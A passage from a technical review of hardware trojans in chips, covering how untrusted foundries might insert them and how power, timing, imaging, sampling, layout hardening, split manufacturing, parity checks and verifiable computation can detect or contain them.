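Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) set the pattern for measurement in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*. They adapted a technique that attackers use to extract keys from a chip's power use. It has five steps:

1. The owner takes a few chips from the batch, runs a fixed set of test inputs on them and records how much power they draw from moment to moment.
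2. The owner repeats each measurement many times and averages the results, which removes most of the measurement noise.
3. From these averages, the owner calculates a fingerprint, which describes the typical power curve and how it varies from chip to chip.
4. The owner takes the same chips apart and compares each layer with the original mask. If they are clean, they become the golden reference. This step comes after the measurements because it destroys the chips.
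5. The owner runs the same tests on all the other chips and flags any whose power curve does not fit the fingerprint.

Averaging cannot remove manufacturing variation. Two clean chips differ slightly in the size and doping of their transistors, so one will draw more power than the other in every measurement. Suppose clean chips draw 100 milliwatts, give or take 5, and a trojan adds 0.01 percent. The extra 0.01 milliwatts is a 500th of the normal variation, so comparing total power would never reveal the trojan.

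The shape of the curve says more than the total, because some kinds of variation raise or lower the whole curve together. In this made-up example, a clean chip always draws twice as much power at moment A as at moment B:

| Chip | Power at A | Power at B | A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, typical | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Clean, draws more power | 105 | 52.5 | 0 |
| Clean, draws less power | 95 | 47.5 | 0 |
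| Infected | 100 | 51 | −2 |

The infected chip's two readings are each within the normal range, but their combination is not. A real curve has many more readings, and A − 2B would not be exactly zero for every clean chip because individual transistors also vary independently. Agrawal and colleagues used a statistical method to separate the variation among clean chips from the rest of the signal, and looked for trojans where clean chips differ least.

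*HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, describes the experiments. The circuits performed AES and RSA encryption. The trojans were timers and comparators (which wait for a particular value), and ranged from 10 to 0.01 percent of the circuit's size. The simulated manufacturing variation was ±2, ±5 or ±7.5 percent. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that their method could detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit.

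With a detection limit of 0.01 percent, the method could in principle detect King and colleagues' processor backdoors, which added 0.05 and 0.08 percent to the gate count. The A2 trigger, at 0.0006 percent of its chip's area, is far too small for it to detect. At that limit, larger trojans can also go undetected in larger chips. In a chip with 100 million transistors, 0.01 percent is 10,000 transistors, or about 2,500 simple gates, which is more than either of King's backdoors needed. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller trojans in chips of this size would require engineers to design the chips differently. All their results came from simulated power curves.

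### Traces of a dormant trojan

A trojan that is waiting for its trigger does much less than an active one, so what is left to measure? The UNM slides divide a chip's power into two parts:

power = (½*CV*² + *QV*) × *f* × *N* + *IV*.

The first part is the power used by switching. *C* is the capacitance that the gates charge, *V* is the supply voltage, *Q* is the charge that briefly flows straight through a gate as it switches, *f* is the clock frequency and *N* measures how much of the circuit is switching. The second part is leakage, where *I* is the current that flows even when nothing switches. A dormant trojan may add almost nothing to *N*, but its transistors still leak. A tester can slow the clock to shrink the first part, which makes leakage a larger share of the total.

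The trojan also affects the circuit it monitors. Its trigger has to connect to at least one existing wire, and Deyati, Chatterjee and Muldrey point out in *Trojan Detection in Digital Systems Using Current Sensing of Pulse Propagation* that this connection adds capacitance to the wire. The gate driving that wire then needs slightly more charge and time to switch it, whether or not the trigger ever fires.

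An attacker can reduce these traces with power gating, a common technique for disconnecting idle parts of a chip from the power supply. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan demonstrated that a trojan using this technique could hide from advanced fingerprinting while dormant. The circuit that detects the trigger presumably has to stay on, though, and it still adds electrical load to the wires it monitors, so an attacker has a reason to keep it small.

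### Measuring one region at a time

A trojan that accounts for 0.01 percent of a whole chip's current may account for 1 percent of the current in a hundredth of the chip. Testers can therefore gain sensitivity by measuring regions separately. They can also compare regions of the same chip, since manufacturing variation tends to affect neighbouring regions in similar ways.

Aarestad, Acharyya and colleagues tried this in 2010 on 45 chips made in a 65-nanometre process, measuring the steady current through four supply connections at once. Each chip could imitate a trojan at any of 4,000 locations by drawing a little extra current there. The researchers used nine locations and ten levels of current, from 8 to 62 microamperes, giving 4,050 sets of measurements with an imitated trojan and 45 without.

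For each pair of connections, the researchers then plotted one current against the other. In clean chips the points lay close to a line, and a trojan near one connection moved its point away from the line. They treated a chip as infected if its point was more than three standard deviations from the line in at least one of the six plots. Resistance in the supply wiring also moved the points, so each chip contained extra circuits to measure and correct for this effect. With the correction, the method detected more of the trojans. But even the smallest trojan current was large for a well-hidden trigger. A2's trigger, for example, would draw at most about half a microampere at a supply of about 1 volt.

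Sensors built into a chip can be closer to a trojan than the chip's supply connections are. The usual sensor is a ring oscillator, which slows when a nearby trojan draws current and slightly lowers the local supply voltage. In *Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Ferraiuolo, Zhang and Tehranipoor (2012) built a network of these sensors into 40 chips made in a 90-nanometre process, along with trojans they could control. They studied how a trojan's size, its location and its level of activity when partly triggered affected the sensors.

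More recent work at the University of Waterloo, *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, used ring oscillators as sensors in a 28-nanometre process and classified every clean and infected device correctly, without needing to activate the trojan. This is encouraging for a modern process, but the result covers only one benchmark trojan, so it doesn't show how small a trojan the sensors can find. The foundry also makes the sensors, so it can see where they are in the layout and could put a trojan as far from them as the free space allows.

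A tester can also take local measurements from outside the chip. A small electromagnetic probe picks up the field from currents directly beneath it and can scan the surface point by point. A quantum diamond microscope maps the magnetic field using defects in a diamond that respond to it. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope* (2022) applies machine learning to such maps. To avoid waiting for a foundry, the researchers used reprogrammable chips and added the trojans by changing the RTL. This is also cheap, but a trojan made from the blocks of a reprogrammable chip is much larger than the same circuit in custom silicon.

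In backscattering methods, the tester aims radio waves at the running chip and records the reflection, which changes slightly as transistors switch and alter the circuit's electrical impedance. A dormant trojan can affect the reflection by adding load to wires that switch in normal operation. The tester can choose the frequency and strength of the radio signal, whereas an ordinary electromagnetic probe can only pick up what the chip emits.

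### Timing the paths

The load that a trojan adds to a wire also delays signals, usually by picoseconds. To measure such a small delay, Li and Lach proposed putting a second register next to the one that normally captures a signal at the end of a path. The second register has its own clock, and the tester moves that clock's tick earlier in steps of 10 to 100 picoseconds until the register captures the signal too soon and the two registers disagree. The path's delay is then the clock period minus the total shift. For example, with a period of 4,000 picoseconds and steps of 50, if the registers first disagree at the twelfth step, the delay is about 3,400 picoseconds.

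Jin and Makris turned many such delays into a fingerprint in 2008. They simulated a circuit for DES, an older cipher, with 163 test patterns. DES has 64 output bits, so each simulated chip had 163 × 64 = 10,432 delays. A standard statistical method reduced these to three numbers per output, giving a point in three-dimensional space. For each output, they drew the smallest convex shape enclosing all the clean chips' points. A chip was suspect if any of its points fell outside the shape for that output. They simulated 990 clean chips and 800 infected ones, with delays varying by up to 7.5 percent. The trojans were three comparators and a counter, taking up 0.13 and 0.76 percent of the circuit's area. A2's trigger, which delayed its wire by about 1 picosecond, would be much harder to detect.

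In 2016, Ismari, Lamech and colleagues described a method that doesn't need golden chips. A timer on each chip measures path delays to within about 25 picoseconds. The tester averages each path's delay across many chips and compares the result with a single simulation of the clean design. Random variation tends to cancel out in the average, but the delay added by a trojan that is in every chip remains.

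Averaging over 100 chips makes independent random variation about ten times smaller, but it also makes a trojan that is in only a few of the chips harder to detect. If one chip in 100 is infected and the trojan delays a path by 50 picoseconds, the average delay rises by only half a picosecond.

### What the back of a chip shows

Imaging shows the chip's structure directly. For a full inspection, a laboratory removes the package, then photographs each layer of the chip before stripping it away to expose the next. Software reconstructs the layout from the photographs, and the owner can compare it with the file sent to the foundry. Some differences will be harmless, since foundries add filler shapes that were not in the original file.

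Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), used a faster method that images only one layer. The standard cells are at the bottom of a chip, under all the wiring, so the researchers reached them from the underside. They removed silicon with a computer-controlled mill, dissolved more of it with choline hydroxide and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope.

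Software then stitched several thousand overlapping pictures into one, flipped it (a chip is mirrored when seen from behind) and corrected a slight distortion, so that every position matched the layout. This let it cut out the picture of each cell and look up which cell the layout had there.

The researchers looked for added gates and substituted cells. Designers fill the gaps between working cells with filler cells, which contain no logic, and a foundry could put extra gates there. Working cells contain vias, small metal plugs that connect a cell to the wiring and look like bright spots, so the software flagged any supposed filler cell that had them. To find working cells that a foundry had swapped for others, the software compared each cell with a reference picture of its type, taken from the same chip. The method therefore needs the layout but no golden chip.

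The experiment was a contest between two teams. Moos had designed the four chips during earlier research, and a foundry had already made them, so instead of adding trojans to the silicon, Moos made ten changes to each layout file. Four changes replaced a working cell with a filler cell, and six replaced one with a different working cell of the same size. The other team searched for mismatches between the chips and the files without knowing where they were. The software's task is the same whether the chip or the file was altered.

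| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False positives | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

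The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false positives. Ruhr University Bochum's press release on the study, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, rounds this to 500 among more than 1.5 million standard cells. The table lists 3.4 million chip cells in all, probably because it includes filler cells. With either total, the software wrongly flagged fewer than one cell in 2,500.

About one alarm in 15 was real overall, but only one in 52 on the 28-nanometre chip. Each alarm comes with a picture, so checking them is manageable. At a minute each, an engineer could check all 554 in just over nine hours. Dust and other debris affected 161 cells, so a clean room would have prevented some of the false alarms. On the smallest chip, a single hair could cover a whole row of cells.

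The result is the best evidence so far that an owner can check a complete chip at the level of individual gates. But the method only detects changes to cells. A foundry that disconnected a GPS check by cutting one wire, as in Polian and colleagues' example, would leave every cell in place. To detect the cut wire, the owner would have to photograph the wiring layers too.

The chips were also small. At the speed the team achieved on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would take about five months to image a 100-square-millimetre processor. Using several microscopes, or faster ones, would shorten this.

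### Different cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues missed three replaced cells, all on the 28-nanometre chip, whose pictures were noisy. They suggested that better microscopes or machine learning might find such changes. They published the pictures and the altered design files as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* so other researchers could look into the cause.

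In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel and colleagues asked whether the pictures were too poor or the cells too similar. To find out, they aligned 50 pictures of each type of cell (or all of them, if there were fewer) and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This gave them a map of each type with almost no noise. They then compared every pair of types that had the same width but different functions. They scored each pair by dividing the number of matching vias by the number of distinct via positions in the two cells combined. If 12 out of 16 positions matched, the score was 0.75. A score of 1 meant that the two maps were identical.

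| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with identical maps | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the closest pairs were a gate and its opposite. In the 28-nanometre library, for example, some inverters had the same via map as buffers, which pass their input on unchanged. Some XOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ, also had the same via map as XNOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs agree. In the 40-nanometre library, the identical pair was a cell that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs 0.

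The researchers also used the maps to search for the changes that Moos had made. They flagged a cell if its vias fitted another type's map clearly better than the map of the type named in the layout. From the same pictures, this method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed, so those misses were not due to poor pictures alone. False positives at 28 nanometres also fell, from 343 to 91, but at 65 nanometres they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together.

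Methods that rely on vias cannot tell apart two cells with identical maps. To find out how much damage an attacker could do with such cells, the researchers made layouts of Ibex, an open-source RISC-V processor, and replaced cells in the logic that decides whether a program has permission for an operation. Replacing two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. The replacements needed no new wiring because their connections were in the same places as those of the original cells.

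The researchers altered only layout files and did not manufacture the processors. They inferred how the replaced cells would look from the existing pictures. The trojan also has no trigger, so a test that attempted a forbidden operation on the finished chip would expose it immediately, and that is an obvious test to run. A version that waited for a trigger would need many more replacements, each swapping a cell for a look-alike in a place where the change is useful.

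### Would sharper pictures help?

Sharper images would reduce false alarms and make it easier to distinguish cells that are similar but not identical. But even a perfect microscope could not distinguish two cells by their vias if the vias are in exactly the same places. The cells must differ physically somewhere other than the vias, because they compute different functions.

Dorschel and colleagues think that exposing the lowest layer of wiring would let an inspector distinguish some pairs of gates, such as an inverter and a NOR gate in the 40-nanometre library. They expect it to reveal little or nothing about the XOR and XNOR gates in the 90-nanometre library. Exposing that layer would also make preparing the chip harder and more expensive. As an extra check where the stakes justify the cost, they suggest taking images that show doping, as Sugawara and colleagues did.

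They predict that the problem will get worse in newer processes, where cells have a more regular structure. The higher scores at 28 nanometres fit this prediction, but they come from a single library, and the three older processes have almost the same average score.

A cheaper defence is to avoid cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five identical 28-nanometre pairs. This increased the chip's area by 0.013 percent, its delay by 0.047 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. The foundry could still put the excluded cells into the chip, but each would replace a cell that looks different, so an inspector could notice the swap. The researchers also want cell library designers to give every cell type its own pattern of vias. Both measures must be taken before manufacture, so they cannot help owners of existing chips.

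### How many chips to open

Weaver warned that a foundry could alter only part of a batch, in which case even a perfect inspection of one chip would not show for certain whether the next has a trojan. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning on Quantum Diamond Microscope* gives the example of a bank's smart cards. A thief might profit from a small share of infected cards and would not need to know which ones were infected.

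If a fraction *p* of a large batch is altered and the owner opens *k* chips at random, the chance of missing every altered chip is

(1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 1 percent of the chips are altered and the owner opens 50, the chance of finding no altered chip is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent. The table also shows how many chips the owner has to open for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

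| Share of batch altered | Chance that 50 opened chips are all clean | Chips to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 60% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

These figures assume a batch so large that opening a few chips hardly changes the proportions. The owner would need to open 258 chips in a batch of 1,000 with ten altered chips, and 95 in a batch of 100 with one altered chip, which would leave five to use.

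The table also assumes that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If inspection catches only half of them, as it did with replaced cells at 28 nanometres, the number of chips to inspect when 1 percent are altered doubles from 299 to 598. Even without such errors, inspecting 299 chips of only one square millimetre, at 40 hours of microscope and computer time each, would take one laboratory about 16 months of continuous work.

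A foundry that alters 1 percent of a batch has only a 1 percent chance of reaching any one device, so altering fewer chips suits mass theft better than an attack on a particular satellite or radar.

Measurement can greatly shorten the search by narrowing down which chips to open. Suppose that 1,000 chips in a batch of 100,000 are altered. Aarestad and colleagues' rule, with its six comparisons, would flag at most about 1.6 percent of the clean chips, or roughly 1,600, if their variation follows a bell curve. If it also flags half of the altered chips, nearly a quarter of the flagged chips are altered. The owner then needs to open only 11 flagged chips for a 95 percent chance of finding the trojan, compared with 299 chips chosen at random from the whole batch.

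This works only if the trojan is large enough to affect the measurements. If it is as small as A2's trigger, the flagged chips are no more likely to be altered than the rest, and the owner again has to open 299 chips. If the foundry has altered the whole batch, no chip stands out, and detection depends on whether the inspector can see the trojan in the first chip opened.

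## Can a chip be built so that a trojan has no room or does no harm?

An owner who cannot inspect every finished chip can still design the chip to make an attack harder. The layout can leave little free space for extra gates, and a second factory can add part of the wiring so that the foundry never sees the complete circuit. If a trojan gets in anyway, other hardware can check the chip's results and reject wrong ones.

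### Filling the gaps

Layout tools leave some gaps between the standard cells because otherwise the wires might not fit. These gaps are usually plugged with filler cells, which a foundry can replace with a trojan, and the chip will still work.

Xiao and Tehranipoor (2013), in *BISA* (built-in self-authentication), proposed filling the gaps with working gates instead. The gates form an extra circuit whose only purpose is to be tested. *Hardware Trust through Layout Filling* explains that one register in the same space feeds this circuit pseudo-random inputs, and another compresses its outputs into a short signature. If the foundry removes or changes any of these gates, the signature should be wrong. Xiao, Forte and Tehranipoor (2014), in *A Novel Built-In Self-Authentication Technique to Prevent Inserting Hardware Trojans*, reported a negligible effect on area, power and speed.

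Designers can rarely fill a layout completely with self-testing circuitry, and a trojan like A2 needs very little space. The self-test also covers only the filling. If the foundry replaces an oversized gate in the main circuit with a smaller one that computes the same function, it gains space without changing the self-test's signature. The foundry can also calculate the correct signature from the layout, so in principle it could replace the whole filling with a small circuit that always outputs that value. Choosing the test inputs after manufacture, as Dubrova and colleagues proposed for other self-tests, would make this replacement harder. Filling the layout also doesn't prevent trojans made by changing the doping, because they need no extra space.

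### Four teams against three experts

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested how well a tightly packed layout keeps trojans out. Fourteen defending ("blue") teams registered, but four, with 23 designers in total, passed the qualifying round. They had to harden six cryptographic circuits of about 10,000 to 264,000 cells, laid out for a realistic 7-nanometre process developed by academics for research. In the original layouts, 16 to 47 percent of the cell positions were empty.

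A "red" team of three experts wrote 36 trojans, six for each circuit. The trojans leaked data, caused faults or wasted power, and each increased the number of cells by less than 0.5 percent. The blue teams did not know in advance what the trojans would be.

The rules banned filler cells and spare gates, because an attacker could delete them. A hardened layout also had to compute the same functions as before, meet its timing limits and obey every design rule of the process, such as the minimum area of a piece of metal. A layout that breaks the design rules probably cannot be manufactured, so a real attacker would have to obey them too.

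All four teams shrank the circuits' outlines and moved cells to break up large gaps. Team B also searched automatically for the best tool settings and added buffers. Team C adjusted the timing settings and spread the remaining gaps evenly along each row. Team A added buffers and logic-locking gates, and sent some wires on detours through the upper layers to use up free wiring space. Team D mainly added buffers.

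The fullest layout had cells in 95 percent of its positions, but no team eliminated all the gaps in any circuit. In the CAST cipher circuit, the winning team, B, removed every gap of 20 or more adjacent positions, which is about the space one version of A2 needs. The red team still added a trojan to that layout without breaking a design rule.

The red team used standard software for making late changes to a layout. Its two less aggressive methods often failed because they could not find room for the trojan. Its most aggressive method removed unnecessary buffers, shrank oversized gates and moved other cells out of the way. This method placed every trojan in every hardened layout, but most of the resulting layouts broke design rules. After the contest, the red team improved its methods and attacked the top three teams' layouts again.

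| Blue team | Trojans placed without any violation: contest methods | Improved methods | Average design-rule violations: contest methods | Improved methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (first place) | 0 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 21 | 8 |
| C (second place) | 1 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 10 | 7 |
| A (third place) | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 | 52 | 35 |

Team B won the contest, but the improved attack succeeded most often against its layouts. Team A's layouts left the attackers with the most violations to repair.

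Without manual repairs, 18 of the 108 improved attacks (17 percent) succeeded, and each automated attack took tens of minutes. The red team repaired some layouts by hand and concluded that an attacker could fix most of them, but not those with more than about 30 design-rule violations or large timing errors. Knechtel and colleagues estimate that with some manual repairs, 84 percent of the improved attacks would succeed completely, compared with 45 percent of the original ones.

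The paper concludes that the contest refutes earlier claims, including one made for BISA, that filling enough of a chip's layout keeps trojans out. But no team used a self-test like BISA's, so the contest did not show whether such a test would have detected the changes.

Most hardened layouts were smaller than the originals and used about the same power, partly because the organisers had deliberately left room for improvement, but hardening them took a lot of labour. The blue teams spent an estimated 3,240 hours on six fairly small circuits, or about 140 hours per designer, and had to fix the last violations by hand. The red team spent about 1,080 hours.

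The organisers told the attackers which registers held sensitive data and what the timing limits were, information a foundry might lack. Nobody manufactured the infected chips, and Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that factory tests might have exposed some of the trojans.

### Wiring the foundry never sees

A foundry that doesn't know what a circuit does has a harder time choosing where to attach a trojan. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory adds the upper layers. The trusted factory can use older equipment because the upper wires are much coarser. In one 45-nanometre process, the wire spacing is 1,600 nanometres in the top layer and 130 in the lowest.

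*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces the technique to a proposal that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford made to DARPA in about 2006. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, later supported much of the work. Test chips had almost no manufacturing faults and lost about 5 percent in performance.

However, in 2013 Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri showed in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* that a foundry could infer 96 percent of the hidden connections. Layout tools keep wires short by placing connected parts close together, so the two loose ends of a missing wire are usually near each other. In a small example, one loose end was 1 unit from its correct partner and 1.41 units from another candidate. The researchers' program joined each end to the nearest candidate after ruling out pairs that made no electrical sense, such as two outputs, and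 pairs that would create an unintended loop of gates.

As a defence, Rajendran and colleagues swapped some of the connection points so that the nearest partner would be the wrong one. They aimed to make half of the reconstructed circuit's output bits wrong, because if all the bits were wrong, the attacker could correct the circuit by inverting every output. After the swaps, the same attack still recovered about 87 percent of the connections.

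These circuits consisted of separate blocks, and only the wires between blocks were hidden. Perez and Pagliarini found that some studies of split manufacturing reported near-perfect reconstruction and others only marginal success. In *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to infer the missing connections. It was 1.21 times as accurate as an earlier attack when the foundry made only the lowest wiring layer, and 1.12 times as accurate when it made the lowest three. It ran in less than 1 percent of the earlier attack's time.

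Giving the foundry fewer layers hides more connections, but then the trusted factory has to make finer wires, which reduces the benefit of outsourcing. Designers may also have to redesign ready-made parts, since standard cells typically use two layers of wiring and memories use four or five. And the owner has to find two factories that have compatible processes and are willing to work together.

Xiao, Forte and Tehranipoor (2015), in *Efficient and Secure Split Manufacturing via Obfuscated Built-In Self-Authentication*, point out that split manufacturing cannot fully prevent untargeted trojans, which an attacker can insert without understanding the circuit. A trojan that only wastes power, for instance, could go almost anywhere. They therefore combine split manufacturing with a form of BISA. Hiding the wires also offers no protection if an insider at the design company gives the foundry the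 netlist, because the netlist lists the hidden connections.

### Locking the logic

Logic locking adds gates that depend on a secret key, which the owner loads into the chip after manufacture. For example, the designer can put an XOR gate on a wire and connect the gate's other input to a key bit. The gate passes the signal unchanged if the key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. The foundry can see the gate but does not know which key value is correct.

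The main weakness is that someone with the netlist and one unlocked chip can often work out the key. A logic solver finds an input for which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the unlocked chip and rules out every key that would have given a different output from the chip's. A 64-bit key has 18 billion billion possible values, but one test can rule out a large share of them. The foundry already has the netlist and may be able to buy an unlocked chip once the product is on sale.

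*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* combines split manufacturing with locking by putting the key in the wiring that the trusted factory adds. The foundry then lacks the key even if it knows exactly how the locking works. Locking alone does not detect an inserted trojan.

### Watching the running chip

A run-time monitor checks a chip while it works, so it can catch a trojan that no factory test triggered. Hicks's BlueChip and Hou's R2D2 both work this way. But a monitor checks only the signals and rules its designer chose. If the monitor is on the same chip, an untrusted foundry makes it too and could disable it. One alternative is to stack a trusted monitoring chip on top of the untrusted one.

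Another approach is to keep the trigger from firing. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a proposal by Waksman and Sethumadhavan to switch the chip off and on regularly and encrypt its inputs. Regular restarts stop a long timer from finishing, and encryption alters a secret input value before it reaches the trigger. However, computing on encrypted inputs can take a lot of computation. An attacker could also base the trigger on a sensor that measures transistor ageing, which a restart does not reset.

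### Parity checks that the foundry cannot predict

*TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) checks a chip's results with a method from fault-tolerant computing. A second circuit takes the same inputs as the main circuit and predicts the parity of certain groups of output bits (whether each group has an even or odd number of ones). A checker then compares the prediction with the actual output.

Suppose the correct output is 1011. One parity check covers bits 1, 2 and 4, and the other covers bits 2 and 3. The predicted parities are even for the first check and odd for the second. If a trojan flips bits 1 and 2, the output becomes 0111. The first parity stays even, but the second changes from odd to even, so the checker raises an alarm. If the trojan flips bits 1 and 4 instead, both parities stay the same and the checker misses the error.

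An attacker who knew which group of bits each check bit covers could always choose changes that cancel out, so TPAD chooses the groups at random and hides them from the foundry. The owner sets switches in the checking circuits after manufacture, with at least 64 switches affecting each check bit. Each additional check bit roughly halves the chance that an error affecting many bits will go unnoticed, so three check bits detect about 87.5 percent of such errors and eight detect 99.6 percent.

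The attacker might also try to hold the alarm signal at "no error". TPAD's checkers therefore send a constantly changing pseudo-random code while they detect no error. A small trusted chip, which an older factory can make, compares this code with its own copy.

| Circuit | Extra area | Extra power | Logic errors detected | How tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRISC processor, 3 check bits | 114–122% | 34% | 87.5% | Simulation |
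| OpenRISC processor, 8 check bits | 157–165% | 60–61% | 99.6% | Simulation |
| Data compressor | 27% | 9% | 99.998% | Test chip |
| Fourier transform circuit | 7.4% | 7% | 99% | Simulation |

Protecting the processor more than doubles its area, because predicting the parity takes nearly as much logic as computing the result. Designers can avoid slowing the clock by adding a pipeline stage. The other two circuits use checks that are specific to their functions and take less area. The compressor, for example, decompresses each result and compares it with the original data. The paper's summary of results for specialised circuits lists the smallest area increase and the highest detection rate together, but the table shows that they come from different circuits.

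Wu and colleagues had the compressor made in a 65-nanometre process and imitated trojans by changing values inside it at random times. The 0.002 percent of errors that escaped detection made the compression less efficient but did not corrupt the data. TPAD also raises no false alarms when a chip works correctly, unlike power and delay measurements. But random errors represent an attacker who knows little about the design.

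The paper reports that TPAD prevents between 96.2 and 99.98 percent of attacks by better-informed attackers. These figures depend on assumptions about how well an attacker can guess the switches. If each guess has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance of getting all 64 right is 0.95⁶⁴, or 3.75 percent.

An attacker could also bypass the checkers, for instance by giving them old, valid data while the main circuit does something else. Wu and colleagues calculate that this would take at least 396 extra transistors in the processor, and they expect an inspection of the chip's underside to reveal them. They acknowledge that the inspection could fail if the attacker replaces filler cells with these transistors. They suggest using filler cells that strongly reflect near-infrared light, so that an inspector could see if any were missing.

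TPAD relies on trojan-free RTL and does not detect leaks through power draw or a hidden radio. It also reports errors without correcting them. The system can retry the operation, but this won't help if the trojan stays active or has damaged the chip.

### Chips from different makers

An owner can also have two foundries make the same design and compare the chips' outputs. If the outputs differ, a trusted processor can raise an alarm or switch the system to a safe mode. With three foundries, the system can use the majority output and keep working.

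Voting among chips from different foundries fails if the foundries cooperate, which Wahby and colleagues consider a real possibility because there are so few. In 2016 they counted 13 top-end foundries in five countries and expected only four to manufacture at 14 nanometres or beyond. Voting would also miss a trojan in the shared RTL, because every chip would give the same wrong answer. Buying separately designed chips would avoid this, but the designs would have to agree on the exact output for every input. Voting does not prevent leaks, and each additional supplier could also steal data.

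### A proof with every answer

Wahby and colleagues asked whether a slow, trusted chip could check a fast, untrusted one without repeating all its work. Many countries have no advanced foundry. They estimated that India's 800-nanometre technology was 100 million times worse than the state of the art, measured by the product of area and energy. An owner limited to such a foundry would gain a great deal from a foreign chip if its answers could be trusted.

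In their system, Zebra, the untrusted chip is the prover and the trusted one is the verifier. Both have a description of the computation the prover should perform, which must consist of layers of additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. The prover sends its answer, and the verifier then sends it queries about the layers, starting with the last.

The verifier reduces the claim that the whole output is correct to a claim about one random combination of the output values. Through a series of questions, it reduces that to a claim about the previous layer, and so on back to the input, which it knows and can check directly. To get a wrong answer accepted, the prover has to keep giving false replies that are consistent with one another.

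The verifier can catch these false replies because each reply describes a simple curve, which the verifier checks at a random point. Just as two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, two of Zebra's curves can meet at only a few. The verifier chooses from about two billion billion points, so a false curve will almost certainly give the wrong value at the chosen one. For a computation with 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is less than 1 in a thousand trillion. This holds however powerful the prover is, provided it cannot predict the verifier's random choices.

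### When the proof pays for itself

Producing a proof takes far more work than the computation itself, so the untrusted chip has to be much more efficient than the trusted one. In Wahby and colleagues' designs, one multiplication used 220 nanojoules in a 350-nanometre process but only 0.21 nanojoules in a 45-nanometre process. Their main comparison paired a trusted 350-nanometre verifier with an untrusted 7-nanometre prover.

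The table shows their results for the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform used in signal processing and some cryptography. The last column compares the two chips' combined energy use with that of a 350-nanometre chip that does the computation alone.

| Size of transform | Verifier's computing energy (microjoules) | Prover's computing energy (microjoules) | Zebra compared with the trusted chip alone |
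|---|---|---|---|
| 64 points | 370 | 0.21 | Worse |
| 1,024 points | 2,700 | 10 | About equal |
| 8,192 points | 17,000 | 150 | 2 to 3 times better |

Even though the prover has to produce the proof, it uses only a tiny part of the energy. The verifier uses most of it, because it has to process all the inputs and outputs on old technology. On another task, multiplying points on an elliptic curve for cryptography, Zebra was about twice as good as the trusted chip alone when it handled several hundred multiplications at once.

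Zebra is worth using only if the untrusted manufacturing process is more than a decade ahead of the trusted one and the computation has tens of thousands of suitable operations. Comparisons, operations on individual bits and memory lookups take many additions and multiplications to express, so the method does not suit an ordinary processor. An owner with a modern, trusted processor would do better to run the computation on that. Even when Zebra is worth using, it requires orders of magnitude more resources than running the computation on the untrusted chip without a proof.

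The verifier also needs a supply of precomputed secret questions and related values. At 10,000 computations a second, about a day's supply fills a 10-terabyte drive. The comparison leaves out the work of preparing these values because it assumes that several thousand verifiers, each with its own isolated prover, can share the same set. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* describes a later system, Giraffe, for which the method is still worthwhile in some cases when this work is included. Zebra's figures come from circuit synthesis, simulation and scaling models rather than manufactured chips.

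### Certifying answers instead of circuits

Zebra's proofs are about what a finished chip has just done, whatever circuits it contains, while formal verification before manufacture is about the design. A rare trigger gives the attacker no advantage, because the verifier checks every answer, including the first wrong one. The check works the same way whether the foundry altered one chip or the whole batch, and whether the trojan is digital, analog or in the doping.

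But a chip that gives only correct answers can still leak secrets. The prover sees the data it works on and could send it out by radio, through variations in its power draw, or through small delays before its replies. Wahby and colleagues therefore require the prover to communicate only with the verifier, and suggest that the two may need separate power supplies and shielding. They treat the complete removal of such leaks as a separate problem.

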